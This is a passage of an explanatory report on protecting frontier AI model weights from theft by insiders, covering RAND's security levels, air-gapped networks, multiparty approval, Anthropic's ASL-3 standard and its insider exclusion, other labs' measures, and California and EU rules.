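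At SL5, the weights used for training and research are on a completely isolated network. Nobody may work on this network alone, and staff inspect its machines about once a week for hidden devices, drill holes and replaced cables. Several people have to review and approve any data that leaves, whether on a drive or on paper. The storage device that carries the data may have at most a hundredth of the capacity needed to hold the full weights. For a 1-terabyte model, the limit is 10 gigabytes, much less than an ordinary USB stick can hold. A model shrunk to a hundredth of its size would just fit, so reviewers have to check what the data is as well as how much there is.

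At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network in total. Fifty researchers with 1-gigabyte quotas could take the same amount at SL3, but at SL5 several people have to approve each transfer. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### What these measures cost

These safeguards would most directly hinder research. RAND notes that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, require full access to the weights. None of them would comply with SL3. A company would have to rebuild its tools or send researchers to an isolated room, where they could not use the internet or take large results out.

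Anthropic has been testing how much isolated networks would slow its work. Its project was to simulate them on a very small scale, along with limited remote connections and matching physical security, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and was running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) said it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon, but it gave no figure for the lost productivity. It also said it had not focused on the physical controls, which would keep a USB drive away from the machines, because it had given priority to other work.

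Closer supervision also burdens employees. At SL3, people with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months, and the company tells employees that it monitors how they use the weights. At SL4, it occasionally tests their integrity. RAND found that the most controversial measures at the higher levels were those expected to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

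Heavy surveillance that treats every researcher as a suspect could give some of them a motive to steal. The Ponemon Institute's 2009 survey linked taking data to a poor opinion of the employer, though it doesn't show which came first. Employees who resent the security team may also be less willing to report a colleague's worrying behaviour, and those reports are useful warnings. RAND cites a US Defense Department study in which people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases that ended in a conviction.

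### Administrators and data-centre technicians

Somebody still has to copy the weights when a company opens a data centre or adds servers. At SL3, several people must approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Nevo calculates that there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the 20 people who can make copies is dishonest. If two of them must agree to every copy, and an honest person always refuses an improper request, a theft requires at least two dishonest people. The chance that the group contains two or more is about 6 per cent.

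That estimate is probably too favourable, because an honest colleague may approve a request out of habit or believe a false explanation. Multiparty authorisation works best when requests are rare enough for people to read them properly. It also fails if people share passwords, as they did at the CIA's hacking center.

The software that controls access needs similar protection, since an administrator who can change it could remove the limits. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to it. At SL4, a change must also stay open for review for at least 24 hours, so more colleagues can see it and object. The logs go over a one-way connection to a separate network, where an administrator like Schulte could not delete them.

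Technicians can touch the machines but usually have no permission to read the weights. Confidential computing is one way to stop them from reading the weights anyway. The chip decrypts data only inside a protected area that the machine's operator cannot inspect. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. But RAND warned in 2024 that the versions then available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, the kind a technician is best placed to carry out. Until confidential computing protects against those attacks, a company also has to supervise the people who work on its machines.

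### Anthropic's security standard

Anthropic adopted its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which is different from RAND's SL3, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected them eventually to be low enough that stealing a model over the network undetected would be very difficult. The limits would not slow copying to a drive plugged into the server itself.

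The standard is meant to protect against "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones. These terms refer to people's access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it for a limited time. A basic insider has no such access, so even a skilled hacker in the sales department would count as one. All 50 people with full access to the weights in Nevo's example would be sophisticated insiders, so the standard is not meant to protect against them.

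Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect. Until 14 May, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's published version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic still requires a second person's approval for everyone who needs the weights, including the insiders it now excludes, but it does not claim that its controls would stop them.

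Critics argued that the exclusion could also apply to people at the cloud companies that host Claude, even their chief executives, because those companies control the machines. Someone at Anthropic, giving a personal impression, replied that the company would still treat a theft by such people as a security incident. They also believed that the standard does cover a partner's employees who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. If so, Anthropic should be highly protected against a data-centre technician with a USB drive, but it makes no such claim about its own researchers who have access to the weights.

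Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections and recommends more for the whole industry. It recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. For the second kind of model, it also recommends restrictions on every insider, including the chief executive. Those restrictions mainly concern misuse of the model inside the company, but separating people's access would also make theft harder. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unless other developers follow them.

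Anthropic's own targets are more modest. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. In October 2026, it added the physical security of data centres to a list of planned improvements, citing the growth of its own data centres. It hopes to complete most of the list by July 2027.

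### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and outside estimates

OpenAI tightened its security in 2025. The Financial Times reported in July that the company had moved some of its technology to computers with no outside connection, put fingerprint scanners in parts of its offices and blocked unapproved internet connections. It had also limited how many employees knew about sensitive projects and strengthened security at its data centres. These changes would make it harder for an insider to reach valuable files or send them out. The newspaper did not report who could still read the weights, which matters more for theft by USB drive.

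Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on RAND's levels. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends roughly SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 does not cover insider threats, so a company could follow the recommendation for a model that helps people make weapons and still be unprepared for theft by its own staff.

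Companies do not usually publish the RAND level they have reached, so outsiders have to guess. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after the reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, put the leading companies at roughly SL3. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. A company that still kept weights on laptops would not meet even SL2, however good its other protections were. The two opinions may describe different companies or different dates, and neither can replace an inspection.

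### What the law requires

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", which includes insiders. Developers must follow their frameworks but can choose the safeguards. The law does not limit how many people may have access to the weights or require developers to block USB ports.

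SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company that caught an employee with a copy of its best model on a drive might therefore not have to report it under this rule. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for policymakers, would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was harmed. This would do more to prevent harm, because the authorities could start looking for the copy before someone used it.

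The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, and it is much more specific than SB 53. Companies that sign it have to plan for attacks by insiders and check the backgrounds of people who could gain access to unreleased weights. They keep a register of every device and place that stores the weights, block copying to devices they do not manage, and set up alerts for any attempt. They also restrict entry to data centres and inspect them for unauthorised devices. A company may use different measures if they achieve the same aims.

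An employee's own USB drive is a device the company does not manage, so the code covers this kind of theft more directly than the Californian law does. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and adds no legal duty to protect weights from insiders.
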